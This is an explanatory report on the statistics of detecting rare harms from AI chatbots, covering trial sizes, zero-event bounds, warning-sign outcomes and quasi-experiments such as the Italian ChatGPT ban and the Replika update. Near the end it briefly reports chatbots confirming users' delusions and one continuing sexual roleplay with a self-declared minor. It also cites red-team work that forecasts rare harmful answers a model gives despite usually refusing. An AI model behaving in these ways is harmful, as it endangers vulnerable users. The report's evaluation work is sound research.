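About 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Suppose a safety measure would reduce that by a fifth, to 0.056%. The formula for detecting that reduction gives 7.84 × 0.001259 / 0.00014², or about 504,000 users per arm. For a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000, detecting a halving takes about 4.7 million users per arm.

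These numbers are large because the trial depends on the number of cases, and most users don't become cases. In the first example, the control group of 504,000 people would include about 353 cases, compared with 282 in the treated group. In the second, the control group of 4.7 million people would include 47.

| Rate without the safety measure | Users per arm to detect a one-fifth reduction | Users per arm to detect a halving |
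|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.07% | 504,000 | 67,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 470,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 353 million | 47 million |

### Who has enough users

A firm with 5,000 staff could put 2,500 in each arm. At a rate of 0.07%, its control group would probably include one or two cases. The firm could reliably detect a halving of the rate only if the harm affected at least about 1.9% of its staff.

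ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 1.2 billion by late September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Even at the lower figure, the first trial would need 0.11% of its users and the second about 1%. A holdback group could be smaller, about 280,000 people in the first case and 3.1 million in the second, because the company could compare it with everyone else.

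Only companies with millions of users can run trials large enough to detect rare harms, and outside researchers would need their cooperation. For the rarest harms, even the largest chatbot barely has enough users. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in a harm that affects one in a million people would take a trial of 706 million people.

A trial with enough users can still have poor data on what happens to them. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If half of the 0.07% were false alarms, a one-fifth reduction in real cases would reduce the flags by only a tenth, and the trial would need 2.1 million users per arm instead of 504,000. Hospital admissions and deaths don't appear in chat logs, so the company would have to link its users to medical records or survey them. If people in crisis are less likely to answer, a survey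 could easily miss many of the 47 cases the second trial depends on.

### What a clean test rules out

Companies often test a product on a small group and find no serious harm. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with such a result. If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

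upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well when n is above about 30.

A test that finds no harm among 10,000 users leaves an upper limit of 0.03% on the true rate of harm. At that rate, 270,000 of 900 million users would be harmed. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a test of this size would find no harm about 90% of the time, yet the product would harm 9,000 of those 900 million users.

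The 270,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. A company that did this for every harm it had not yet seen would spend its safety budget badly. The paper recommends starting with a realistic estimate based on all existing knowledge, such as the record of similar products, and then updating it to reflect that no harm was observed.

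The rule also assumes that the observations are independent and that the people tested resemble those who will use the product. Ten thousand chats from 1,000 people contain less information than chats from 10,000 people. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to sets of test prompts, which developers often write by varying a few templates. The effective sample size is

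n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With ten chats per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 chats are worth about 5,300 independent ones.

A test that finds no harm is much more informative about common harms than rare ones. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test with 299 independent prompts has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful answers. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, getting that chance below 5% takes 29,956 prompts.

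### Warning signs as outcomes

Suicide prevention researchers have long faced the same problem, and their trials show how much the required sample size depends on the outcome measured. A French team planned to test StopBlues, an app and website, in a population where about 0.215% of people attempt or die by suicide each year. According to *The PRINTEMPS study*, detecting a fall to 0.190% would require 1,229,350 people, even with individual randomization.

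Other researchers measure something more common that they expect to precede the harm. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme* describes a programme in rural Gujarat that aims to reduce suicides and attempts by a fifth. But the researchers based the sample size for its school trial on suicidal thoughts, which about 19% of Indian adolescents have. They calculated that they needed 2,866 students, or 4,557 after allowing for similarity among students in the same cluster. *A culturally adapted manual-assisted problem-solving intervention (CMAP) for adults* randomized 901 people and used repeat self-harm as its main outcome because it is a strong risk factor for death by suicide.

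AI developers can reduce the required sample size further by judging the model's replies. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares how models handle risky conversations with and without an added safety layer. The researchers needed only 197 conversations per model to detect a small-to-moderate difference in how often a model directs the user to the right level of help.

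The warning sign may not track the harm. Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, where a substitute outcome supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts the real outcome in the population in question. Even a sign that predicts the harm well isn't enough, because a treatment can change the sign without changing the harm.

Suppose a chatbot company starts answering every mention of suicide with the same scripted message and a phone number. Some users find this cold and stop mentioning it. The share of conversations the company flags falls by half, and a trial with 67,000 users per arm correctly detects the fall, even though just as many people are suicidal as before and some have lost a place to talk about it. Conversely, a chatbot that earned people's trust could look more dangerous because users would tell it about more of their distress.

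A company can check whether a warning sign tracks the harm by running at least one trial large enough to measure both. If both fall, the sign becomes more credible for trials of similar safety measures. A safety measure that works differently, such as a limit on daily use instead of a change to the AI's replies, would need its own check.

### Enrolling people at higher risk

A trial can also recruit people who are more likely to suffer the harm. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* enrolled people with about a 4% risk of attempting suicide within 18 months, and planned for 6,500 per arm to detect a 25% reduction. Health officials had said they were unlikely to adopt the programme for a smaller reduction. The trial needed fewer people than the French requirement partly because it looked for a larger effect. A 25% target would also have cut the French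 requirement to about a fifth.

*A randomized controlled multicenter trial of post-suicide attempt case management* describes a Japanese trial that recruited people who had already attempted suicide and expected 15% of its control group to have another event within a year. The trial needed about 420 to 520 people per arm.

In the invented population described at the start, a tenth of people are vulnerable. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in cases takes about 37,000 people per arm in a trial of the whole population, but only 6,700 in a trial of vulnerable people. The smaller trial would not measure any effect on people who are not vulnerable, who account for 450 of the 950 cases. A warning that helps someone with a history of psychosis might do nothing for a healthy person who is gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot.

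### Repeated measures and past behaviour

Averaging several surveys of a person's mood gives a steadier result than asking once. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four surveys reduces the required sample by about 38%. Adding more surveys can't reduce it by more than half at that correlation, because each person's answers are similar. An analyst who counts one person's twelve bad weeks as twelve independent cases will greatly overstate the evidence. People who feel worse may also stop responding, and frequent questions about loneliness could affect how lonely people feel.

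For rare events, following people for longer may help more. If different users showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, 0.07% a week would add up to 3.6% of users over a year. If the same users showed them all year, the figure would stay at 0.07%. A company would need to know which is closer to the truth before planning a longer trial.

Researchers can also adjust for how people were doing before the trial, which removes some of the variation between them. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* assumed a correlation of 0.5 between scores before and after treatment. With that correlation, adjusting for the earlier score can reduce the required sample by a quarter.

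This adjustment works much less well for rare yes-or-no outcomes. In the invented population, knowing exactly who was vulnerable would reduce the required sample by only about 2%, because most vulnerable people never come to harm. The adjustment must use behaviour from before the random assignment, whereas the four-week ChatGPT trial adjusted for minutes of use measured afterwards.

### Pooling across firms

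About 200 firms with 5,000 staff each could together run the trial that needs 504,000 people per arm. Suicide researchers in the Netherlands combined sites this way. According to *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)*, the relevant services across a whole province agreed to take part, so the researchers could use deaths as their main outcome. They calculated that they needed at least 184 deaths a year, and the province had recorded 365 in 2017.

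To pool their data, firms would have to agree on what counts as a case and randomize staff within each firm, so that differences between firms don't distort the comparison. Even then, the average could hide harm that a product does at only ten of 200 firms. Firms that volunteer are also likely to be more careful than average, and if they can withdraw their data after seeing their own results, the pooled estimate will look too favourable.

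### Catastrophes that have not happened

None of these methods lets a deployment trial measure the risk of something like an AI-assisted biological attack that kills millions. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot for a year and nobody causes a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 900 million per user, which allows for up to three catastrophes among the same number of users the following year. So even data on every user can't rule out a catastrophe next year. Splitting those users into two trial arms wouldn't help, because both arms would record zero catastrophes.

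A single catastrophe during the trial would not show whether the safeguard works either. If the safeguard made no difference, the attacker would still have a 50% chance of being in the control group of an evenly split trial. Data from past users is also a poor guide to the next model, which may be able to help with attacks that the old one could not.

A company could instead randomize a filter and count how often users obtain dangerous information. The count would be useful, but it is the hardest kind of warning sign to check because nobody can compare it with catastrophes that have not occurred. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests may be stopping curious people but missing a skilled attacker.

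Developers can estimate how often a model will produce rare dangerous answers without waiting for users to find them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. The researchers then used the ten riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

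The method assumes that the test questions resemble those people will ask, and its results depend on which questions happen to be in the test. It predicts only what the model will say, not whether someone could use the answer to kill people. Human uplift studies test that. For these studies, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This takes about two-thirds more participants than 80% power. A study with 110 people, split evenly, would have 95% power only if the effect were about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The paper also advises researchers not to treat a non-significant result as evidence of safety. They should decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and test whether they can rule out more, much as the MASAI trial did for missed cancers.

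Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger tests of the same kind once a harm is too rare for any feasible test to detect. Kaur says they should instead state that clean results can't show the system is safe from that harm, and say what other evidence they are relying on.

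## Estimating effects when nobody randomized

Organizations release most AI systems without randomizing who gets access, and the launch is usually over by the time anyone asks about harm. Researchers can still study people whose access changed for some outside reason, such as a regulator's ban, a late launch in one country or a cutoff in a formula. Economists call this a quasi-experiment. It can cover a whole country, and nobody has to agree to go without AI. But without randomization, the study relies on an assumption about how people with and without access would have compared if neither group had the system, and no data can fully confirm that assumption.

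| Design | Comparison | Assumption | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same people before and after a launch | Nothing else changed the outcome at that time | Look for similar jumps on dates when nothing launched |
| Difference-in-differences | The change where the system launched, minus the change where it did not | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount | See whether they moved together before the launch |
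| Synthetic control | The treated group and a mix of untreated groups that tracked it before the launch | The mix would have kept tracking it | Pretend that the launch happened earlier |
| Discontinuity | People just above and just below a cutoff | Nothing else changes at the cutoff, and nobody can choose a side | Look for people bunching on one side |
| Encouragement | People who got an invitation or reminder and people who did not | The invitation went out as if by chance and matters only through use | Confirm that it changed use |

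### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in one region but not in the next. Harm reports rise from 4.0 to 5.0 per 1,000 people where the chatbot launched, and from 4.2 to 4.6 where it did not. A before-and-after comparison would blame the chatbot for the whole increase of 1.0. But reports rose by 0.4 without it, so

effect = (5.0 − 4.0) − (4.6 − 4.2) = 0.6 per 1,000

The regions don't have to start at the same level. Looking only at changes removes lasting differences between them, such as a younger population, and subtracting the second region's change removes anything that affected both, such as a holiday. Events that affected only one region at about the time of the launch can still confound the estimate. The method assumes that there were none, which is usually stated as the assumption that the regions would have followed parallel trends without the launch.

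Trends can be parallel in absolute or percentage terms, and the choice sometimes changes the conclusion. If reports in the second region had risen from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000, an analyst who expected equal absolute changes would have predicted a rise from 4.0 to 4.5 in the first region. Because the actual rate there was 5.0, the analyst would conclude that the chatbot added 0.5 reports per 1,000. An analyst who expected equal percentage changes would have predicted 6.0 and concluded that the chatbot prevented 1.0. Comparing regions with similar starting rates is safer.

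Analysts usually check the assumption by looking at earlier periods. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) did this unusually thoroughly in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. Earlier studies had estimated that ChatGPT reduced requests for help from strangers online by anywhere from 0 to 25%. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect was zero. They found false effects as large as the published ones at those dates, because trends in different types of community had been diverging for years.

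At the real launch, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. In six communities devoted to idle curiosity, posts fell by 18% (p = 0.002). The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the launch caused the fall. Those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the same hobby communities, so the earlier trend explains the whole fall.

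### A writing tool that reached Australia late

Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. All users in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from October 2, 2023, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the control group for those eleven weeks.

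The tool changed the petitions substantially. Their median length rose by 54 words, from 110, their vocabulary became more varied, and the texts became more similar to one another. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to AI to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The tool may have had no effect or hurt petitioners somewhat, and a large benefit is unlikely. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who let AI write a petition may feel less ownership of it and share it less, though they did not test this.

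The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, so petitions written without AI dilute it, but probably not seriously, because Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access. A bigger weakness is that the main analysis has only one control country, Australia. It held a national referendum on October 14, 2023, two weeks into the comparison, and the campaign could have affected which petitions people wrote and signed. A sample of hundreds of thousands of petitions does not remove bias from an event that affects a whole country. However, the trends matched before the launch, and adding New Zealand and India to the comparison gave similar results, which makes it less likely that events in Australia explain the findings.

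Change.org had better data because it ran A/B tests of the tool from April to September 2023. But Corpus and colleagues worked from public petitions and could not tell which users had been in which group, so they had to discard those 26 weeks and rely on the Australian delay instead.

### Launches that reach groups one after another

The standard regression for a staggered rollout compares each group that has just received the system with all groups whose access did not change at that moment, including some that already had it. If the system's effect on those earlier groups is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimated effect.

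In an invented example, a system adds 1 harm report per 1,000 customers in its first three months at an office and 3 in the next three months, and nothing else changes. The early office gets the system at the start of the second quarter, and the late office gets it at the start of the third.

| Harm reports per 1,000 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office | 10 | 11 | 13 |
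| Late office | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Reports rise by 1 at the early office between the first and second quarters and stay level at the late one, which gives the correct estimate of +1. Between the second and third quarters, they rise by 1 at the late office, which has just received the system, and by 2 at the early office, which now serves as the control, so the estimate is −1. The standard regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero, although the system did harm at both offices from the day it arrived.

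Newer methods avoid this by using as controls only groups that do not yet have the system. This leaves less data to work with. In the example, only the first comparison can be used, and it tells us nothing about the second quarter of use because every office has the system by then.

The best-known study of a phased AI launch, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examines an assistant for customer-support agents. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) summarizes the early evidence from customer support and writing as showing that AI mostly raised productivity and that less experienced workers gained more. Support agents may well get better at using an assistant over several months, so those who got it first would make poor controls for those who got it later.

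*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* shows how much the choice of method can matter. It uses several methods to analyse the records of the software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI.

| Method | Estimated increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 compared with April 2026 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, allowing for one company-wide shift when the target was announced | 42% |
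| The same, comparing developers only within the same month | 22% |
| Only developers who had not yet adopted AI as controls (two versions) | 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level |

The first figure, the company's simple before-and-after result, is higher partly because it describes the last month of the study, when developers used AI most, while the others average over all the months after adoption. The researchers prefer an estimate of 46% for April 2026, which includes a gain that grows as a developer accumulates AI-written code. They think the lowest figures understate the effect because those methods attribute the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 to a general trend rather than to AI. They may be right, but new models and pressure from management arrived in the same months, and a developer who ships more code for any reason also accumulates more AI-written code.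 AI very probably raised the count, but the data don't show by how much.

The engineers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

### A usage target that fell at different times

Gong and colleagues studied a medical-device company that staggered a policy change by accident. The company had required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. In July 2025 headquarters halved the target in a memo that some branches took for a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others followed, and 15 still enforced the old target in December.

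After a branch switched, each of its employees sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a 30% fall. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by 2.7, with a standard error of 4.6, so the data are compatible with no change or with a loss of up to about 12. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Gong and colleagues ran most of the checks this design allows. Before the switch, trends were similar in branches that switched and branches that did not, and a method that does not use earlier switchers as controls gave similar results. The researchers also reshuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the real estimates for total queries, low-quality queries and sales lay far out in the tails of the reshuffled results. Employees' query counts clustered at 200 until their own branch switched and then at 100, which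 confirms that their behavior changed on the switching date.

The evidence on sales is weaker than the evidence on queries because only eight branches had sales data. Local personnel departments also decided how to interpret the memo. A branch that passes on good news quickly may be better run in other ways, and if its management was improving that summer, sales could have risen without the new target. The similar earlier trends make this less likely but don't rule it out.

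### Microsoft's coding agents

In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers could use two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers and estimated that adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

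The adopters in this estimate used one of the tools in the week of January 5. For comparison, the researchers randomly divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data to relate the adopters' output to that of the ten groups, then used it to project the adopters' output without the tools from January to the end of April. The 24% is the difference between that projection and their actual output.

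This method removes lasting differences between the two kinds of engineer and anything that affected the whole company, but not changes in an engineer's work that coincide with adoption. Someone who starts a new project in January has more code to write and more reason to try a coding agent. If half the adopters were starting such projects and the projects raised their output by 48%, the study would have found a 24% gain even if the tools were useless. That is an extreme case, but a milder version could explain part of the result. Adoption also spread through teams. The odds that an engineer would try Copilot CLI were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager already used it. An event that affects one part of the company, such as a product deadline, could therefore affect many adopters at once.

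The control group may also be biased, because it includes only engineers who avoided the tools until the end of the study. Suppose 10% of engineers in both groups stop coding in February, perhaps to go on leave or change jobs, and half of the remaining non-adopters try a tool later and drop out of the control group. People who stopped coding then make up 18% of the controls but still only 10% of the adopters. The adopters would appear to have gained 10% even if the tools did nothing.

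Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the tools had arrived on October 6, 2025. The false launch had an estimated effect of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%), so adopters were not obviously pulling ahead in the autumn. This is reassuring about older trends, but the test can't detect projects that began in January or controls who stopped coding in February. The gain also lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April. That makes brief excitement about a new tool a less likely explanation, though a long project would also produce a lasting gain.

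In a second analysis, the researchers compared each engineer's weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they did not use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Differences between engineers can't explain this result, because each engineer is compared only with themselves. But differences in how much time an engineer had for coding each week could. An engineer on holiday neither uses a coding agent nor merges code, and an engineer with a week full of meetings does little of either. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association.

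Coding agents in 2026 are far more capable than the Copilot of 2022, so a gain of 24% is believable. The true effect could still be smaller or larger, since non-random comparisons in the data from Cui and colleagues' trials produced some estimates that were too high and others that were too low. Microsoft gave Claude Code to selected divisions and individuals first. If it had assigned some of those places by lottery, it would have had a control group with almost no extra effort. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, also found a larger gain from Copilot CLI (25%) than from Claude Code (11%), and a lottery would have made that comparison much more convincing.

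### When people lose access

A ban or sudden withdrawal avoids much of the self-selection problem, because users don't choose to lose the product. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. Three analyses compared software developers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using their public activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code.

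| Analysis | Sample and controls | Period | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | Over 8,000 users; Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | New software releases about 50% less likely |
| Second version, 2024 | Over 36,000 users; Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | Less experienced users produced more; experienced users did slightly less routine work |
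| *Beyond Code*, 2025 | 88,022 users; France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output 6.4% lower, with novices losing most |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that in the first two working days of the ban, the chance that a developer published a release on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. This first result was fragile. Releases are rare, and of the eight estimates for those two days, covering four measures of output in two groups of users, only this one was statistically significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper in 2024 with one that reached a very different conclusion. It found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record any output in the same two days, which Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret as a sign that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

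Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, object that a few days are too short to observe an effect on software projects, which go through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their longer window captures more of that work, but it also leaves more time for other events to affect Italy and its neighbours differently. The two teams also counted different activities as output. The 6.4% fall is an average that includes developers who didn't use ChatGPT, so the implied loss for those who did is larger. If a quarter of Italian developers relied on ChatGPT that spring, each of them would have had to lose about 26% of their output. That is a large effect for a four-month-old product, especially since developers could still use GitHub Copilot, other chatbots, or a virtual private network that hid their location.

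An outside event is evidently not enough to establish an effect if researchers can choose the outcome, the time window and the control countries after seeing the data. Corpus and colleagues reduced this problem in the Change.org study by registering their main analysis in advance.

In a more recent withdrawal, a US export control directive cut off access to a single model, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8 as controls. It estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, but the interval (−1.4 to +4.3) includes zero.

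The share of pull requests merged within a week can't support the claim in the paper's title. Before Fable 5 came out, that share was already 93% among its future users, so it could have risen by at most seven percentage points. Of the merged pull requests in a sample of 2,019, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, usually without anyone else's approval. A stronger model could have solved harder problems or made fewer mistakes without changing the share merged within a week.

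### Cutoffs and invitations

Some rules treat people differently depending on which side of a cutoff they fall. At Stanford Hospital, an algorithm scores each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100. When the score reaches 65, it alerts the patient's nurse and doctor, who then go through a checklist together. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably about as ill as one who reaches 66, but only the second triggers the alert.

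*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared about 950 patients whose scores were within seven points of the cutoff of 65. The risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower (0.8 to 20.1) just above the cutoff than just below it. Patients did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, and their ages and other illnesses did not jump there. Emergencies also showed no significant jump at the cutoff in units where staff did not see the scores.

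The result applies only to patients near the cutoff, who were a tenth of those admitted. It is also not very secure, because the interval included zero when the researchers added patients more than nine points from the cutoff. The estimate for deaths was 0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher, so the study can't show whether the alerts saved lives.

Encouragement designs use a nudge that changes how many people use a system. Microsoft's first Copilot trial randomized its nudge, an emailed invitation. Where nobody randomized, a researcher might find that an app showed a promotional banner only in some cities. If the banner raised daily use from 20% to 30% and average loneliness by 0.02 points, the researcher could divide 0.02 by the difference in use, 0.10, as in a randomized trial. The result would be an estimate that daily use raised loneliness by 0.2 points among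 the people the banner persuaded. Without randomization, though, the researcher must also assume that the company did not choose cities where loneliness was already rising.

### Quasi-experiments on harm

Researchers have mostly used these designs to study output. The hospital study is an exception, because its outcomes are medical emergencies. The study of the software company also recorded some warning signs. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but they would not have reversed a change because of a security flaw that nobody had noticed.

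The clearest attempt to use a chatbot update in this way concerns Replika, the companion app. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Their share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season does not explain the change. A different update in June 2023 did not produce a similar rise.

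*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those percentages refer to the same 3,072 posts before the update and 9,721 after it, they represent about 4 and 63 posts. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but the total number of posts also tripled, and upset people have more reason to post. The share could have risen without anyone's mental health getting worse if unhappy users who had been silent began to post. To rule that out, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the update, including those who never post.

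The Replika study is also about the harm of removing a feature, in this case roleplay. It suggests that a sudden safety measure can distress people who have grown attached to a product, but it cannot show whether the roleplay had been harming anyone. The company removed the feature worldwide when only Italy had acted, so it lost the obvious control group, users in other countries.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 as another natural experiment and examines users' reactions in the first 48 hours. Two days are enough to observe a protest but not a lasting change in wellbeing. The paper recommends launching new models gradually and keeping both models available for a period, to soften the loss. If the developer chose at random which users to move first, those still waiting would also serve as a proper control group.

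Researchers could use outages to learn what happens when people suddenly lose access to a chatbot, though most outages last only hours. No published study appears to have used an outage to measure harm.

Age restrictions offer a better opportunity. Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations on November 25, 2025. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change. Turning 18 also alters other parts of life, but it did so in earlier years too, so subtracting the earlier gap between the two ages would remove most of that effect. Again, no such study appears to exist.

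The comparison would have to use people's real ages. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), Character.AI enforces its age limits weakly and young people can easily sign up with a false date of birth, so many of the 18-year-olds in the company's records may be younger. Researchers would also need to look for both harms and benefits from restricting access. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collects accounts from users, some of whom say that companion chatbots comfort teenagers and that a restriction takes this comfort away. Another describes a chatbot that continued a sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage.

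Health records would give reliable ages and outcomes, but most teenagers in them would never have used the site. Suppose 5% of 17-year-olds used it regularly, 1% of all 17-year-olds have a mental health crisis in a year, and the restriction halved that risk for the regular users. The overall rate would fall from 1% to 0.975%, and even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 2.5 million people in each to detect that drop. The same comparison among regular users alone would need about 4,700 people per group, but researchers would need the company's help, or a very large survey, to identify the regular users.

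## What deployment data can and cannot show about harm

Most of what companies know about harm comes from observational deployment data rather than trials or quasi-experiments, and different kinds of data support different conclusions. Companies can use logs to estimate how often something appears in conversations, while case reports can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to look for. Crash records for driverless cars come close to measuring a causal effect, but for reasons that mostly don't apply to chatbots.

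### How OpenAI counted users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three serious problems. It wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It then used a detection system to flag real conversations that seemed to match. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the results into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

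| Sign | Users active in a given week | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one category, so adding the rows would overstate the total. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. Its announcement doesn't give the detection system's error rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how the models scored on test conversations, but it doesn't give those error rates either.

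Error rates matter a great deal when a condition is rare, because

share flagged = share with the condition × detection rate + share without it × false alarm rate

Suppose 500 of a million users, or 0.05%, show signs of psychosis. A detection system flags 90% of them, which is 450 people, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000. It therefore flags about 1,450 users, or 0.145%. The reported rate is nearly three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of the flagged users are false alarms.

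The true figure could be well above or below OpenAI's 0.07%. If the system detected 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true figure would be about 0.02%. If it wrongly flagged no one but missed half of the real cases, the true figure would be 0.14%.

A company can estimate how many flags are false alarms by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, the system misses 50 people among nearly a million it doesn't flag, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 20,000 users to find one.

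In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method, having AI models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. More than 95% of the ratings the researchers checked were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale. That check is too lenient for a rare category, because a model that rated every "moderate" conversation as "severe" could still pass it.

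Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% can't be compared, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies might mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

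### Why distress among users is not evidence of cause

ChatGPT has 560,000 possibly psychotic or manic users a week. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to care how ChatGPT replies to them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are in distress. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

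Those background rates also don't show that ChatGPT is harmless. The 12.6% figure covers a year and comes from young adults in one country, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week and includes only people who wrote to ChatGPT about their intentions. Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show whether ChatGPT had caused their distress.

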